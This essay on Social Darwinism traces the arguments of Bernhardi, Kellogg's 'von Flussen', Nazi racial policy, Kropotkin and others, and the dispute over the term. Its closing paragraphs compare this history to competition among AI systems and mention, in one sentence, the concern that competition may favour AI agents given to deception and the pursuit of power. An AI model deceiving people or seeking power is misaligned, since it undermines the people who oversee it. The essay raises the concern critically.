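Friedrich von Bernhardi, a retired Prussian general, thought nations had to compete by fighting. In *The Inevitability of War* (1912), he calls war a "biological necessity". He argues that the qualities that win wars are mainly spiritual and moral and also advance culture, so war gives more room to the peoples who deserve it. He fears that without war, "inferior and degenerate races" would overpower healthy ones through their numbers and "the power of capital".

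But peoples compete in peacetime too, and one that has more children and makes more money is winning that competition. Bernhardi refused to count such a victory, so he can't have believed that whoever prevails is better. He was selective about military victories as well. He allowed that several weak nations might together defeat a strong one, but predicted that the strong nation would win in the end because of its greater vitality. A coalition defeated Germany six years later, and anyone who reasoned this way could explain that defeat away.

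The American biologist Vernon Kellogg heard a fuller version of the argument during the First World War. Kellogg was a pacifist who helped to run food relief in occupied Belgium and France, and for several months he lived with German officers at their army's headquarters. Kellogg (1917), in *Headquarters Nights*, describes long evenings of debate with a German zoologist serving as a captain, whom he calls Professor von Flussen. The professor's case went roughly as follows:

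1. Human groups resemble different species of ant. Members of one group may help each other, but the groups themselves must fight.
2. Ruthless struggle between groups improves the human species.
3. The group with the most advanced social organization should therefore win, and should impose its way of life on the others or destroy and replace them.
4. Germany has the most advanced organization.
5. The war will test this. If Germany loses, it has evolved along the wrong line and deserves to lose.

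In the fifth step, the professor accepts that the war could prove him wrong, but he had decided who ought to win before this test began. Kellogg adds that the professor was certain of a German victory, and would rather die than live in a world so "perversely resistant to natural law" as to let the Allies win. If victory shows which side natural law favours, an Allied victory could not violate that law.

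Treating victory as the only proof of who was right also removed any reason for restraint during the war, since a commander who spared a village might be holding back the better side. Kellogg says the professor was otherwise warm-hearted but opposed all mercy and was ready to use any means to win.

Kellogg accepted that evolution had shaped humanity, but replied that mutual aid had contributed more than anything else to human success. His arguments made no impression. He gave up his pacifism because he came to believe that only force would work against people who thought this way.

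Kellogg was writing for American readers in the year their country entered the war, and he summarizes the professor's views without quoting him at length. In the article *Who Was von Flussen?*, Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education draws on a historian's research to identify the professor as the zoologist Otto zur Strassen. Branch leaves open whether Kellogg described his views fairly, and doubts that belief in evolution was a significant cause of the war. That doubt seems justified, because Bernhardi also wanted war for colonies and power, which a general could want without believing in evolution.

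### The Nazis and Darwin

Nazi Germany combined eugenics with a war between supposed races. The state sterilized about 400,000 people under a 1933 law. The regime later killed more than 200,000 disabled people, murdered about six million Jews and killed millions of others, many of them in a war to take land in the east.

The American historian Richard Weikart argues in *From Darwin to Hitler* (2004) that Darwinism weakened the belief that every human life is sacred, which made it easier for educated Germans to accept the killing of people they considered inferior. He denies that Darwinism leads logically to the Holocaust. Hodgson (2024) notes in *Social Darwinism Revisited* that the book received crucial funding from the Discovery Institute, which supports work on intelligent design. The funding is a good reason to check Weikart's evidence carefully, but it does not show that he is wrong.

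Robert Richards, the historian who tried to derive an "ought" from human evolution, is Weikart's best-known opponent. He writes that most scholars of Hitler's rule do not argue for a strong link between Darwin's biology and Hitler's racism, though they often use the vague term "social Darwinism". Richards traces much of that racism to other writers, especially Houston Stewart Chamberlain, who rejected Darwin's theory. Hodgson adds that Hitler does not mention Darwin in *Mein Kampf* and did not believe that humans had evolved from apes. Weikart replies that Hitler wrote a great deal about struggle between races and the higher development it was supposed to bring, and did not need to name Darwin to use such ideas.

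Weikart is right about the language of struggle, which presumably made the policies sound more scientific. Richards has the better case on where the hatred of Jews came from. People had persecuted Jews for many centuries before Darwin, and nothing in the theory of natural selection singles them out. Hitler had also ranked the races before any struggle could test them.

Near the end of the war, though, Hitler accepted the result of the struggle. According to his armaments minister, Albert Speer, Hitler said in March 1945 that the German people had proved the weaker and that the future belonged to the stronger people of the east. He was then ordering the destruction of factories, bridges and power supplies that Germans would need to survive. He had judged a people's worth by whether it won, so once Germany was losing, he had no reason to care whether Germans lived.

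### The same biology on the other side

Many people drew peaceful or socialist conclusions from the same biology. The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin had travelled in Siberia as a young officer and seen animals struggling against snow and hunger much more than against each other. In *Mutual Aid* (1902) he argued that the species whose members help one another do best, and presented this as a development of Darwin's own ideas. Hodgson quotes him as saying "competition is not the rule either in the animal world or in mankind".

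Alfred Russel Wallace was a socialist. Leonard notes that he campaigned for public ownership of land, minimum wages and free bread for the destitute. In 1890, Wallace argued that selection would work better under socialism, because women who did not need a husband's income could refuse to marry idle or selfish men.

Opponents of war had biological arguments too. David Starr Jordan, a biologist and the first president of Stanford University, said that war damages a population by killing its fittest young men while weaker ones stay home and become fathers. Jordan was a eugenicist, so he agreed with Bernhardi that selection should improve the race and disagreed only about what war selects. The historian Paul Crook describes a broader "peace biology", whose supporters denied that laws of nature force people to fight.

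The zoologist Peter Chalmers Mitchell was one of the British critics. *Peter Chalmers Mitchell and antiwar evolutionism in Britain during the Great War* (Crook, 1989) presents him as an early spokesman for those who object to generalizing from animal behaviour to human war. In 1896, however, Mitchell himself had published an anonymous article arguing on biological grounds that England should prepare to fight Germany.

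Hofstadter concluded in *Social Darwinism in American Thought* that Kropotkin's interpretation of Darwinism was "as logical as Sumner's". Kropotkin's may well be better biology. But if Kropotkin means that people should help each other because helpful species succeed, he is making the same inference as Bernhardi and disagrees only about what succeeds.

### Who is supposed to compete

These writers could reach such different conclusions partly because they chose different competitors. They all also rejected some winners.

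| Writer | Competitors | Winners the writer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sumner | Individuals | People who survive because of poor relief |
| Ross | Races | Immigrants with larger families |
| Bernhardi | Nations | Peoples who prevail through numbers and capital |
| Von Flussen | Groups with rival forms of social organization | The Allies, if they won |
| Kropotkin | Species and communities | Centralized states, which had crushed the guilds and free cities he admired |

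The choice matters because a gain for one kind of competitor is often a loss for another. A soldier who dies holding a bridge may help his nation survive, but he has no more children. A merchant who sells rifles to the enemy may enrich his family but help defeat his country. Biologists can study selection among individuals and among groups, but no one can determine from their findings whether to care more about the soldier or the nation. Von Flussen thought only the state mattered. Sumner would have been appalled by that view, because he wanted the state to leave individuals alone.

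These men mostly chose competitors that made their existing loyalties look scientific. Bernhardi, a general, believed that nations prove their worth in war. Carnegie, who had made a fortune in business, thought that competition there picked out the best people. The people these theories harmed, such as Carrie Buck, had almost no say in them.

Hardly any of these writers valued survival for its own sake. They valued self-reliance, their race, their nation or mutual help, and used survival as an argument for it when the facts seemed to fit. Hofstadter opens his conclusion with a complaint by the philosopher William James about people who do worship survival for its own sake, which James called "the strangest intellectual stopping place ever proposed by one man to another".

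### The argument over the label

Almost none of the people who used selection as a standard for policy called themselves Social Darwinists. The French anarchist Émile Gautier was one of the first to use the term prominently, in his 1880 tract *Le darwinisme social*. He attacked people who used Darwin to defend capitalist competition, and thought that Darwin's principles, properly applied, favoured cooperation.

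Hodgson searched a large database of academic journals for the term "Social Darwinism" and found only 126 articles and reviews published up to 1939 that used it, most of them not in English. Critics of militarism and racial struggle wrote many of these, and he found only one writer, in 1907, who openly advocated Social Darwinism. In 1932 the American sociologist Talcott Parsons extended the term to any use of variation and selection to explain social change. The earliest description of Sumner as a Social Darwinist that Hodgson found dates from 1933, and the earliest suggestion that Spencer was one dates from 1937, more than thirty years after his death.

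Hofstadter's book made the term "social Darwinism" common in 1944. According to the historian Robert Bannister, Hofstadter described two phases. Defenders of free markets used Darwin first, and after about 1896 defenders of imperialism, racism, eugenics and even socialism did too. Leonard thinks Hofstadter was torn because he disliked both free markets and biological explanations of society, but many of the reformers he admired for opposing free markets were enthusiastic about biology. Hofstadter did record some of the reformers' racism and eugenics, but most readers remembered only his attack on Spencer and Sumner.

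In *The Survival of the Fittest Is Our Doctrine*, Bannister observed that nineteenth-century reformers disagreed about much else but agreed in accusing their opponents of combining Darwin's ideas with free-market economics. In the 1988 preface to his book *Social Darwinism*, he asked readers to study how people used the label in debate instead of trying to identify the Social Darwinists.

Mike Hawkins defended a broad use of the term "Social Darwinism" in 1997. He defined it as the world view that biological laws govern human beings, population growth causes a struggle for existence, inherited advantages spread and give rise to new species, and the same process explains much of human culture. Leonard and Hodgson complain that he applies this definition unevenly. For example, Kropotkin seems to fit it, but Hawkins is reluctant to include him. Hodgson suspects this is because Kropotkin was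 on the left.

Bannister and his successors are right that Hofstadter's picture of businessmen quoting Darwin was badly exaggerated. But as Leonard acknowledges, the rarity of the term "social Darwinism" is weak evidence that the idea was rare. The word "racism" was also rare before the 1930s, even though racism was common. Wyllie's research is better evidence because he looked at what businessmen said. Hodgson stresses that several of the people who called Spencer and Sumner social Darwinists sympathized with the Soviet Union. This helps explain why they disliked the two men, but it doesn't show whether they interpreted them correctly.

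Hawkins's definition is also limited because all five of its beliefs are about how the world works. A person could hold all five and think the results terrible, as Thomas Huxley nearly did, or reject them all and still think that whoever wins a fair contest deserves to win. Classifying someone as a Social Darwinist by this definition therefore doesn't establish whether they thought that winning makes something good.

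### What the history can show

This history does not refute the inference from fitness to goodness. People have also killed in the name of religion and equality, and few conclude from this that equality is worthless. If being fitter made people better, the forced sterilization of Carrie Buck would show only that officials misjudged who was fit.

Libertarians also reply that eugenics was government planning and had little to do with free competition. Reason, a libertarian magazine, accuses Hofstadter of distorting Spencer's views and linking him to forced sterilization. The evidence supports much of this reply. Leonard finds in *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism* that the American social scientists who led the labour reform movement were especially attracted to eugenics. The British socialist Sidney Webb said that no consistent eugenicist could believe in laissez-faire, because a eugenicist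 must "interfere, interfere, interfere!" A government that followed Spencer's law of equal freedom would not have sterilized Carrie Buck.

The reply doesn't support Spencer's prediction that refusing relief to the poor would improve later generations. Refusing relief needed no surgeons or compulsory institutions, but it rested on equally poor evidence about heredity. The officials' bad choices also don't show that competition selects well.

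Despite both replies, anyone who uses selection to justify a policy should still say what the selection is supposed to achieve and how others could tell if it was failing. If Virginia had needed to show that sterilizing Carrie Buck would make someone's life better, a competent lawyer could have asked whose life and had her baby properly examined. By calling her unfit, the state's witnesses made a judgement about her worth sound like a medical finding.

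The same question applies to competition among AI systems. A minister might say that the best model should win, then restrict a foreign model because customers are switching to it. There may be good reasons to do so, such as a risk of spying, but the minister has switched from a competition between models to one between countries, and should defend that switch. A government that treated winning an AI race as proof that its values were good would also have von Flussen's reason to abandon those values until it had won.

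Some of this history does not apply to AI. Withdrawing an unprofitable model is not comparable to sterilizing a woman against her will, unless the model has experiences or interests of its own. Most people who want AI companies to compete freely do not propose to coerce anyone, though others may still bear the risks of that competition.

People who want to control the competition can also learn from this history. Ross thought that free competition was favouring the wrong people, and Dan Hendrycks thinks that it may favour the wrong AI agents. The resemblance doesn't discredit Hendrycks, because he objects to deception and the pursuit of power, which researchers can look for in an agent's behaviour, whereas Ross judged people by their ancestry. Rules for software also don't require anyone to operate on a person. But whoever writes the rules can confuse what is dangerous with what is inconvenient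 to them. For example, a large AI company might support safety tests that only large AI companies can afford, and sincerely believe that its smaller rivals are the unsafe ones.
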